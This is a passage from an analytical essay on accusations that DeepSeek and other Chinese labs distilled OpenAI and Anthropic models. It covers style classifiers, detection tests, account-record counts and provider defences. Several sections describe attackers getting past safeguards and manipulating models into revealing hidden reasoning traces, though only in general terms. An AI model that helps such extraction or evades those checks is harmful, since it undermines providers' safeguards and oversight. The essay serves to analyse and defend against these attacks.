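Deliberate copying would also explain why a model gives another model's name, if some of the copied replies mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI. But a copier could find and delete most of those replies with a simple text search. A model can also learn heavily from another without taking its name. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet its replies mostly named Microsoft as its developer, alone or with OpenAI. The habit can also disappear between one test and the next. After many reports that Moonshot's Kimi introduced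 itself as Claude, RedUSERS ran the headline *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* ("Kimi no longer introduces itself as Claude", 2026).

### Classifiers of writing style

A model's style is harder to hide than its name. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 10,000 texts from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. It was correct for 97.1 percent of new texts, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9 percent when they shuffled the words of every text, and 91.4 percent when another model had paraphrased it. The differences between models are therefore largely in word choice and content. For example, GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on".

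Fine-tuning passes these habits on. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, one from Meta and one from Google, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart then fell from 96.5 percent to 59.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. If DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on ChatGPT's answers, one would expect V3's writing to resemble ChatGPT's.

Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that its classifiers attributed about 74 percent of the R1 texts it sampled to OpenAI's models. According to Digital Journal, Copyleaks trained three classifiers on texts from four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's) and accepted a label only when all three agreed. The company reported a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent. Windows Central described the result as a unanimous vote that DeepSeek's outputs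 "were generated using OpenAI's models". Shai Nisan, Copyleaks' head of data science, was more cautious and described a strong stylistic similarity.

The low false-positive rate is less reassuring than it looks because it measures how often the classifiers attribute a text to the wrong model. R1 wrote all the texts in question, so every one of those OpenAI labels was wrong about authorship. Whether the labels are a sign of copying depends on how often the classifiers would give the same label to text from a model whose developer had copied nothing.

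Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of the classifier's training, then ran the classifier on that model's texts. It assigned 82.8 percent of the texts from Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, to ChatGPT, and it also tended to assign Claude's and Gemini's texts to ChatGPT. When V3 was left out, 76.0 percent of its texts were assigned to Phi-4, and so at most 24 percent to ChatGPT. DeepSeek could hardly have copied Phi-4, which came out in the same month as V3. This kind of classifier picks the closest style among the models it was trained on, and ChatGPT's style is close to that of many models. Copyleaks' method can decline to label a text, so its 74 percent is somewhat stronger evidence than the 82.8 percent for Grok. But its three classifiers were trained on the same four model families and could easily make the same mistake, and the company had a product to promote.

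Lee and colleagues measured similarity differently, by having a model score how alike two answers were from 1 to 5. V3's answers scored 4.10 for similarity to GPT-4o's, below two of Alibaba's models and above Claude (3.74) and Llama (3.63). When they counted shared pairs of words instead, V3 dropped from third to sixth among the ten models from other developers.

Their results for reasoning models are weaker evidence of distillation than they first appear. On mathematics problems, R1's answers scored 4.68 for similarity to those of o1-preview, higher than the 4.50 for the finished o1. That would strongly suggest distillation if the small models that DeepSeek openly trained on R1's answers had scored as high for similarity to R1, but they scored no more than 3.78. The measure is therefore picking up something other than distillation, perhaps how much reasoning each model shows or how neatly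 it sets out a solution.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a style match should change someone's mind. Since DeepSeek admits to contamination, the choice is between contamination alone ($C$) and deliberate copying on top of it ($D$). For a piece of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid C)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly the two explanations predict the evidence.

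Suppose someone starts with a 30 percent estimate that DeepSeek deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, or odds of 0.43. A classifier then labels most of the DeepSeek model's texts as OpenAI's. Suppose the chance of that result is 90 percent if DeepSeek copied deliberately and 75 percent if OpenAI's outputs only contaminated its training data. These numbers are illustrative, but the 75 percent is plausible given how the classifier of Sun and colleagues labelled texts from Claude, Grok and Gemini. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, which raises the odds to 0.51 and the estimate to 34 percent.

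The result depends on the assumption that contamination alone produces a match 75 percent of the time. If that figure were only 30 percent, the ratio would be 3 and the estimate would rise to 56 percent. Anyone using a style test as evidence of copying therefore has to measure how often models also match when their data is contaminated but no copying took place.

Similar clues add less evidence than they seem to. Five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the estimate from 30 to 52 percent. But V3's style and its use of ChatGPT's name are not independent, because V3 could have learned both from the same web pages.

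### Comparing a model with an earlier version

After DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, some observers claimed that its style had become more like that of Google's Gemini. Such a change is better evidence of training on Gemini's output than a resemblance in a single version, because it excludes whatever the two versions of R1 have in common. But any Gemini text in the training data could have come from Google's API, a public dataset or an outside supplier.

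Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the research. They take an answer $y$ from a possible teacher and measure how well the suspected student predicts it, compared with an earlier model from the same developer:

$$\text{score} = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

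Here $\ell$ is the average negative log-likelihood per token, $S$ is the student and $R$ is the earlier (reference) model. A high score means the student has become better at predicting this teacher's answers. The test requires the student's probabilities, which are available for R1 because its weights are public.

The method worked well on models whose teacher Rawat and colleagues already knew. It picked the right teacher for all 19 students they had trained themselves, and for the seven public models they tested that others had trained on R1's answers. In one trial it succeeded after the student had seen only 32 examples. A method this sensitive can give a positive result even when the student has seen far too little text to add much ability.

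When the researchers applied the test to R1, o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview both ranked near the top of the possible teachers. They also looked for a quirk of o1, which uses unusual characters outside the basic English set more often than other models do. Models they trained on o1's answers predicted o1's text better with those characters left in, by 0.06 to 0.07 on their scale. For R1 the difference was 0.94.

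This is the most direct published sign of o1's text in R1, but Rawat and colleagues call it preliminary, with good reason. The reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is far smaller than R1 and older than V3. The score would therefore include anything DeepSeek's later models learned from the web, as well as anything DeepSeek copied. The difference is also thirteen times as large as in models known to have learned from o1, which suggests that the old reference model is inflating the result. The V3 base model or R1-Zero would be a more informative reference, since both share R1's pre-training.

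The test is also weakest for teachers whose reasoning is hidden, such as o1. When Rawat and colleagues removed the reasoning from R1's answers and kept only the conclusions, their success rate in recognising R1's known students fell from 100 percent to zero. They also do not know which teacher the test would identify if a second model had rewritten the answers before training, as DeepSeek says V3 did with R1's first reasoning examples.

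In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) address another difficulty, deciding how high a score has to be. They train one set of models on the teacher's reasoning and another on reference answers alone, then see which set the suspect resembles. In a small trial with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, this method identified every distilled model at a 2 percent significance level. To settle the question about DeepSeek, researchers would have to train the second set on web text that contains OpenAI's answers, so that the comparison accounts for contamination.

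### Evidence that would separate copying from contamination

Useful evidence has to be likely after copying and very unlikely after contamination. A watermark may meet this standard. It is a hidden pattern that a provider adds to a model's text by using a secret key to guide the choice between plausible next words. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta showed that a student model can inherit a teacher's watermark. They compared the student's text with the teacher's text under the real key and under many decoy keys. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, they detected 79 percent of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45 percent when it depended on three. Further training on unmarked text can weaken the signal. The largest student they tested had 8.2 billion parameters, a small fraction of V3's size.

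Even the lower figure gives a likelihood ratio of 450, so a positive result would raise the 30 percent estimate to 99.5 percent. A negative result would lower it only to about 19 percent. The 0.1 percent applies to models that never trained on marked text. A model trained on marked answers that ordinary users had posted online could also test positive. To distinguish the two cases, the provider would need a key that it used only for the suspected accounts. Nobody has reported finding an OpenAI watermark in V3 or R1.

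Rare shared errors could do a similar job without any planning by the provider. If OpenAI's model always gave the same wrong melting point for an obscure compound, and the error appeared nowhere on the web, finding it in R1 would be hard to explain by contamination. Models do seem to differ in how they answer such questions. Tian used questions about obscure numerical facts to catch a service that secretly swaps one model for another, and the test caught 97 percent of the substitutes while wrongly flagging 3 percent of honest sessions. Tian did not test whether a student inherits such errors from its teacher.

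The best test would use prompts that were never on the web, and OpenAI may already have them in its records of the suspected accounts. For each prompt, OpenAI could take the reply it sent in 2024 and generate 999 new ones from the same model with the same settings. Contamination would make R1 better at predicting all thousand replies, because they share a style. Only training on the replies OpenAI sent would make R1 consistently assign them a higher probability than the new ones. The effect might be too faint to detect if DeepSeek had rewritten the replies or used them only briefly. OpenAI could run the test on R1's weights without DeepSeek's cooperation, but it has published no such result.

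## What account records show about the scale of copying

OpenAI has not published its records of the accounts it blocked in 2024, so outsiders cannot tell how much text, if any, DeepSeek took from OpenAI's models before V3 and R1 came out. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have made larger and more specific accusations. The most detailed counts come from Anthropic and concern its own model, Claude. They are fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek used Claude heavily in July 2026, but they reveal little about how DeepSeek trained V3 and R1.

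### OpenAI's statements to Congress

In its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the US House Select Committee on China considered it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. It relied mainly on a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had got past safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract "reasoning outputs". OpenAI also told the committee that the employees had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.

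This went well beyond what OpenAI had said in January, when it was still "reviewing indications" about DeepSeek. The main objection to the idea that DeepSeek copied o1 is that o1 hid its reasoning, and that objection is much weaker if DeepSeek's employees recovered the hidden text. But "reasoning outputs" could also mean the step-by-step working that GPT-4o includes in an ordinary answer when a customer asks for it. The committee published no logs or sample requests that would show which was meant.

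OpenAI wrote to the same committee again on 12 February 2026, in a memo that Mahmood lists as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). It based these claims on an internal review of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. According to the memo, as quoted in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the employees had written code to obtain model outputs.

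FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described the memo as new evidence of distillation. The memo made a more detailed accusation, but OpenAI was again summarising records it did not release, and press coverage of the memo includes no count of accounts or requests. Much of the memo also concerned DeepSeek's next model, and that part could not help explain R1.

John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, treated it as settled that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI. He said Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*.

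### Anthropic's first counts

Anthropic published the first counts for named companies on 23 February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its reply. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for over 150,000, or less than 1 percent of the total.

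Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers and fraudulent accounts to get it.

The content of DeepSeek's requests matters more than their number. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for written-out reasoning, for grading, and for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thought the rewritten questions were meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. These requests look much more like preparing training data than comparing DeepSeek's model with Claude, which would only require sending test questions. However, Anthropic published no examples of the exchanges and gave no dates for the campaign.

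The evidence about MiniMax was stronger because Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. Any customer might want the latest model, so this does not prove that MiniMax was collecting training data. But Anthropic also found that the timing of the traffic matched MiniMax's public product plans.

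Other providers had made similar complaints that month. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

In April the White House made the same accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* says the release immediately drew accusations of copying. A summary by the security company Aviatrix says the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, the most capable Claude model on general sale.

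### The advisory's impossible dates

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published the US government's most detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens through millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

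The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024 to produce training data for R1 and other models. They listed twelve models that they said DeepSeek had used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, so it could not have used most of the listed models to train the original versions.

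| Model on the agencies' list | Available from | First major DeepSeek release that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Updated R1, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
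| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI never used. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025. At most three of the twelve models were therefore available before R1's release.

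The agencies may have used "V3" and "R1" for whole families of models. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for updates until December 2025, so every model on the list could have contributed to some version of V3. This explains the R1 claim less well, because R1's last separate update came out in May 2025, before Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released. It also leaves a second error unexplained, since August and September are not ordinarily called "mid-2025". The agencies may have combined records from different periods under one heading.

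If the list refers to the later updates, it cannot explain the R1 model that alarmed investors in January 2025. The only models on the list that could have been that model's teachers are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. The list omits OpenAI's o1, although the agencies say DeepSeek was after reasoning ability and o1 was the obvious source. The list is too careless for this omission to be strong evidence that DeepSeek did not copy o1, but it also offers no specific support for the claim that R1 copied o1's reasoning.

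The agencies also listed the abilities that DeepSeek had extracted. Most involve writing, answering questions, acting as an assistant or coach, legal work and agents. The list does not include competition mathematics. This fits better with the idea that DeepSeek used GPT-4-class answers to teach its models to respond to general requests, where R1-Zero was weak, than with the idea that it copied the reasoning R1 is known for.

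The list for Moonshot has similar problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights under a licence that permits distillation, so using it required no improper access to OpenAI's API. It also names both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are the same Google model. The agencies may have copied model names from raw records without checking what each one referred to.

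The accusation may still be true. Intelligence agencies may have intercepted messages or other evidence that they cannot publish, and the advisory was meant to help companies recognise suspicious traffic. But its passage on DeepSeek gives no account numbers, volumes or sample records, so readers have to rely on the agencies to have summarised their evidence carefully, and the errors are a reason to trust that summary less.

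Traffic data alone also can't establish the agencies' conclusion that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show distillation to be the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. A company could buy a great deal of text and still owe most of its progress to its own base model and reinforcement learning.

### The larger counts of September 2026

Two days later, Anthropic published much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat intelligence report for September. It said it had disrupted attacks from seven Chinese companies since February and gave volumes for five of them. The table also includes an earlier count for Alibaba, from an accusation Anthropic made in June. Uren (2026) details that accusation in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

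| Published | Company accused | Period of the activity | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets or uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, avoiding censored topics |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
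| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | – |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, agents, software engineering |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, customers' requests |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, customers' coding requests |
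| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Cleaning reasoning traces, grading, writing tasks |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Replayed customer sessions, grading |

The two Alibaba figures overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The later figure averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day, compared with 640,000 for the earlier one. Alibaba may have sent more requests in June and July, or Anthropic may have gone back and linked more accounts to it.

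In two weeks of July, DeepSeek sent about 860,000 exchanges a day, for a total about 80 times the number Anthropic had attributed to it in February. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the July figure includes customer requests that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of forwarding to Claude. So part of the rise may reflect people using DeepSeek's service rather than researchers writing more prompts.

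Anthropic reported that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, or about 30,000 a day. Moonshot's total of 23 million requests over three months averages about 250,000 a day. If those ten days were typical, forwarded requests made up only about an eighth of Moonshot's traffic. Anthropic has not published a similar figure for DeepSeek.

Anthropic's account of Moonshot differs from the government's. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Anthropic described the campaigns it had found as aimed at its Opus models, and said that only one distillation case in its report involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. The one attempt on Fable that it described in detail was by Zhipu, which gave up after running into Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic, which has the logs, has not publicly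 confirmed the government's claim. Moonshot could have obtained Fable's answers by a route that Anthropic did not see, or Anthropic could have left the case out of its report.

The totals also leave out companies that obtained Claude's answers without using their own accounts. Anthropic said SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for image recognition, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also accused MiniMax of setting up a shell company to resell access to Claude and OpenAI's models so it could collect customers' exchanges with them. The report gives no figure for either case.

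### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI made a new accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the reasoning that its models hide from customers. OpenAI said the operators had manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. It linked a central part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

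Anthropic had said much the same about DeepSeek and Moonshot, accusing them of recovering full reasoning traces that Claude's API was meant to return only in protected or summarised form. Hidden reasoning was therefore less secure in 2026 than the providers had intended. This does not show that anyone could have done the same to o1 in autumn 2024, when OpenAI used a different system.

The most recent accusation against DeepSeek came on 28 October, when The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) summarised the story, which cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. The two models that reportedly benefited were Moonshot's Kimi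 K3.1 Pro and an upgrade of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, launched on 17 October.

That left DeepSeek about six weeks to collect Astra's answers and train on them. This could be enough time to upgrade an existing model, since supervised fine-tuning can take hours or days, but it is probably too little to build a new base model around Astra. So "relied heavily" most likely refers to the later stages of training.

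The sources may know more than anyone could learn from an account log, particularly if they worked at one of the Chinese companies and saw what went into training. But readers cannot tell who the sources were or what they saw. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) noted that no public technical evidence confirmed the allegations.

### How a provider connects accounts to a company

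Before a provider can accuse a company of distillation, it has to judge that a group of accounts belongs together, that the company is behind them, and that the company is using the replies to train a model. The evidence usually gets weaker at each step.

Account records most easily show which accounts belong together. Anthropic said the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, a combination very unlikely to arise by chance among thousands of unrelated customers. Examining accounts individually is less useful because spreading the work out makes each one look fairly normal. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy programmer with an AI agent could easily produce.

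Providers then look for evidence that identifies the people behind the group. Anthropic used IP addresses, which show where on the internet a request came from, and metadata, the technical information sent with each request. It said the metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their systems. Anthropic described its attributions as "high confidence" but did not publish the details of the matches, perhaps partly because doing so would show the companies what to hide.

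Shared resellers make it harder to attribute requests to a company. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that assigned every request from shared accounts to their biggest user would overcount that company's requests and undercount the others'. Anthropic separated the traffic in this case, but it has not said how many exchanges it could not assign or how often it expects its assignments to be wrong.

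Forwarded customer requests are better evidence than most, because large numbers of requests from DeepSeek's users could only have come to Claude from DeepSeek or a business handling its traffic. Anthropic said the forwarded material included internal documents from a Chinese technology company and login details for a Russian government database. Anthropic could confirm the route by sending marked requests to DeepSeek and checking whether they reached Claude, but it has not described such a test.

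The third judgement, about training, is often an inference from the content of the requests. A request to rewrite a reasoning trace in a standard format has few plausible uses other than preparing training data. A request to fix a bug could come from a company collecting examples, or from one of its engineers who needs the bug fixed. Anthropic sometimes had more direct evidence. It said that SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. If so, Claude's logs would record parts of the training process.

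### What an exchange count leaves out

DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges could amount to far fewer training examples. An agent sends a new request after each step of a task, so a single programming session may take dozens of exchanges. If every session took 50, the total would represent 242,000 sessions. Nobody has published the average number of exchanges per session or the number of tokens in a typical exchange.

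Many exchanges produce no new training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude mainly to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and counted 770,609 exchanges in one such process over ten days. Another company, which Anthropic did not name, sent over 12,000 requests to find out which techniques would reveal Claude's reasoning, and most of them failed. Companies also discard duplicates and poor answers before training, and the provider can't see this.

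Some of the use has nothing to do with imitation, such as Alibaba's work on its infrastructure. The US agencies also said that MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software development. Such use still breaks Anthropic's rules, but not all of it should be counted as training text.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the student model learned, because a strong base model can gain a great deal from about a thousand well-chosen examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been quite valuable if they covered a skill its model lacked, while millions of requests on topics the model already handled well might have added little.

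The counts may also be too low. They include only activity that Anthropic detected on its own models and could attribute, and for some of the accused companies they cover only a few weeks. They exclude anything DeepSeek took from OpenAI or Google during the same fortnight in July. Anthropic says the true scale is a serious threat, and it has a commercial and political interest in people believing this, because it competes with these companies and used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. That is a reason for someone else to check the records, though inventing attacks in such detail would be a large risk for a company whose customers and investors rely on its honesty.

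None of the dated counts covers the period before R1's release. The February post gives no dates, and it concerns Claude rather than OpenAI's models. The public evidence for the original accusation still consists of OpenAI's statements, the anonymous reports from January 2025 and an advisory with unreliable dates. Heavy use of Claude in 2026 makes it somewhat more believable that DeepSeek was willing to train on a competitor's answers in 2024. But it is weak evidence of how much DeepSeek did so then, because by 2026 the practice had spread, better tools for it existed, and DeepSeek was trying to catch up with much stronger models.

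### Replies from the companies and the Chinese government

DeepSeek has said very little in public. In February 2026, neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Bloomberg's questions about OpenAI's memo. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared later that month. Jayaprakash's (2026) Reuters story on Anthropic's September report included no reply from the accused companies. In October, the Thai news site RYT9 reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not yet commented on the Astra story.

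DeepSeek's most specific denial is still its 2025 statement to *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. This directly contradicts what OpenAI told the House committee only if the "reasoning outputs" ended up in R1's training data. The denial does not cover Claude or the models DeepSeek released in 2026. DeepSeek's silence is not an admission, particularly since the company seldom talks to reporters and could face legal claims over anything it said.

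The Chinese government has been quicker to respond. Its foreign ministry dismissed the White House's April accusation as "slander", according to an Ars Technica report summarised in 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reported that the commerce ministry replied on 9 September to the US agencies' advisory, which had been released the day before.

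DeepSeek's customers could help test at least one of the accusations, because some will have saved the replies they received in July 2026. Researchers could run the same prompts through Claude Opus and DeepSeek's published models, then check whether the saved replies more closely resemble Claude's or DeepSeek's. Style classifiers can tell most models apart very accurately, but this would be harder if DeepSeek's models had already learned to write like Claude.

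## What providers, courts and governments can do to limit it

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that they had made it much harder to extract their models' hidden reasoning. These technical defences are the best-measured limits on copying through an API, although the measurements are the companies' own. Legal limits are weaker, because US courts might not enforce the contract terms that forbid distillation, and a company in China could ignore a judgment. The US government has made strong accusations against DeepSeek and others, but its one drastic restriction on access to American models lasted at most a few weeks.

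### Returning less to the customer

The simplest technical limit is for providers to leave log-probabilities out of API replies, which stops a rival from training a student model to match them directly. The protection is modest, because student models in the experiments described earlier made large gains from text alone. Honest customers also lose a convenient measure of the model's confidence, which some use to decide when a person should check an answer.

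Withholding the reasoning trace seems to protect more. Anthropic tested this by training student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and scoring them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Students trained on full traces scored 80.4 percent, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent, according to a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (许 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). OpenAI made a similar comparison on coding and defensive security work, and students trained on exact traces reportedly did better there too (O'Shei 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

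How much protection 8.6 points represents depends on the student's score before training. Summaries preserved 72 percent of the gain if the student started at 50 percent, but 44 percent if it started at 65. Kopiczko and colleagues found that summaries worked about as well as full traces, but their students were much weaker. Exact traces may matter more to a student that is already good at the task. If so, hiding them would be more useful against a company like DeepSeek than those earlier results suggest.

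A provider that hides its model's reasoning also has to keep it hidden. Claude's API returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a new check that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. The check applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several models, and to every account on the newest two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On some models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or by a linked account.

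Some legitimate software breaks as a result. Developers often shorten a long conversation by replacing its older parts with a summary, or they add a reminder or a new tool halfway through. They can now either rewrite their software to use Anthropic's replacements for these techniques or let the API drop the affected reasoning. In the second case, Claude may need many more tokens to finish the task. People who use Anthropic's own applications do not have to change anything.

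OpenAI took a similar approach. Its API drops stored reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message, and a classifier checks the model's tool calls for leaked reasoning before the customer receives them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reported that, on an in-house test, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

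Anthropic measured the effect of its defenses on real traffic. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic measured this by the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

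Both results are encouraging, but neither shows how much less the copiers' own models will improve. OpenAI's test used six AI models as attackers, and a determined company may use a method that they did not try. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its figure would also fall if distillers moved to accounts it had not noticed or to another provider. Even one percent of a very large set of extracted data may contain the thousand or so good examples that were enough to greatly improve a model's mathematical ability in the *s1* and *LIMO* experiments.

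Customers who never meant to copy anything also lose access to the reasoning. O'Shei objects that these customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to see what an agent is doing. A trace often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes a database.

### Checking who is buying and how much

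Providers can restrict who opens an account and how much each account may use. According to Uren, would-be users in China face barriers including blocks on Chinese internet addresses, phone verification, payment card requirements and live biometric identity checks. These barriers make each false account more expensive and give the provider more details for linking accounts to one another. They also turn away some legitimate customers who lack the right documents or do not want to give an AI company a face scan.

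Volume caps work less well when a campaign spreads its requests across many accounts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign in the spring of 2026 averaged only 26 exchanges a day from each of more than 25,000 accounts. A cap low enough to stop it would have made the service useless to many paying customers. Caps are better at catching a careless buyer who sends everything from a few accounts.

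The provider therefore has to judge what the requests are for. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI told American companies to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large business. They also recommended that model providers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records, since a campaign spread across several services may look small to each one.

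Innocent requests often look like attempts at distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, lists the main ways of extracting data from a model to train another and says each has benign uses. A student may ask for each step of a proof, and a company may have one model grade another's answers to decide which to buy.

Anthropic now uses a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. Because most requests are innocent, even that low rate can produce many mistakes. Suppose a provider receives a billion requests a day, of which 3 million come from distillers, and its classifier catches 90 percent of those. With a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1 percent, it would correctly flag 2.7 million requests and wrongly flag about 1 million,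 so more than a quarter of the flagged requests would be innocent.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that such a safeguard blocks, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive for a distiller, but honest customers also pay when the safeguard blocks their requests by mistake.

Providers close accounts when they are confident enough that the accounts are being used for distillation. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for it, some within two hours of their first attempt. OpenAI bans whole networks of accounts at once, and in some weeks the total has reached tens of thousands, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. These totals show how hard the companies are trying, but they are weak evidence of success because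 many bans could also mean that distillers replace their accounts easily.

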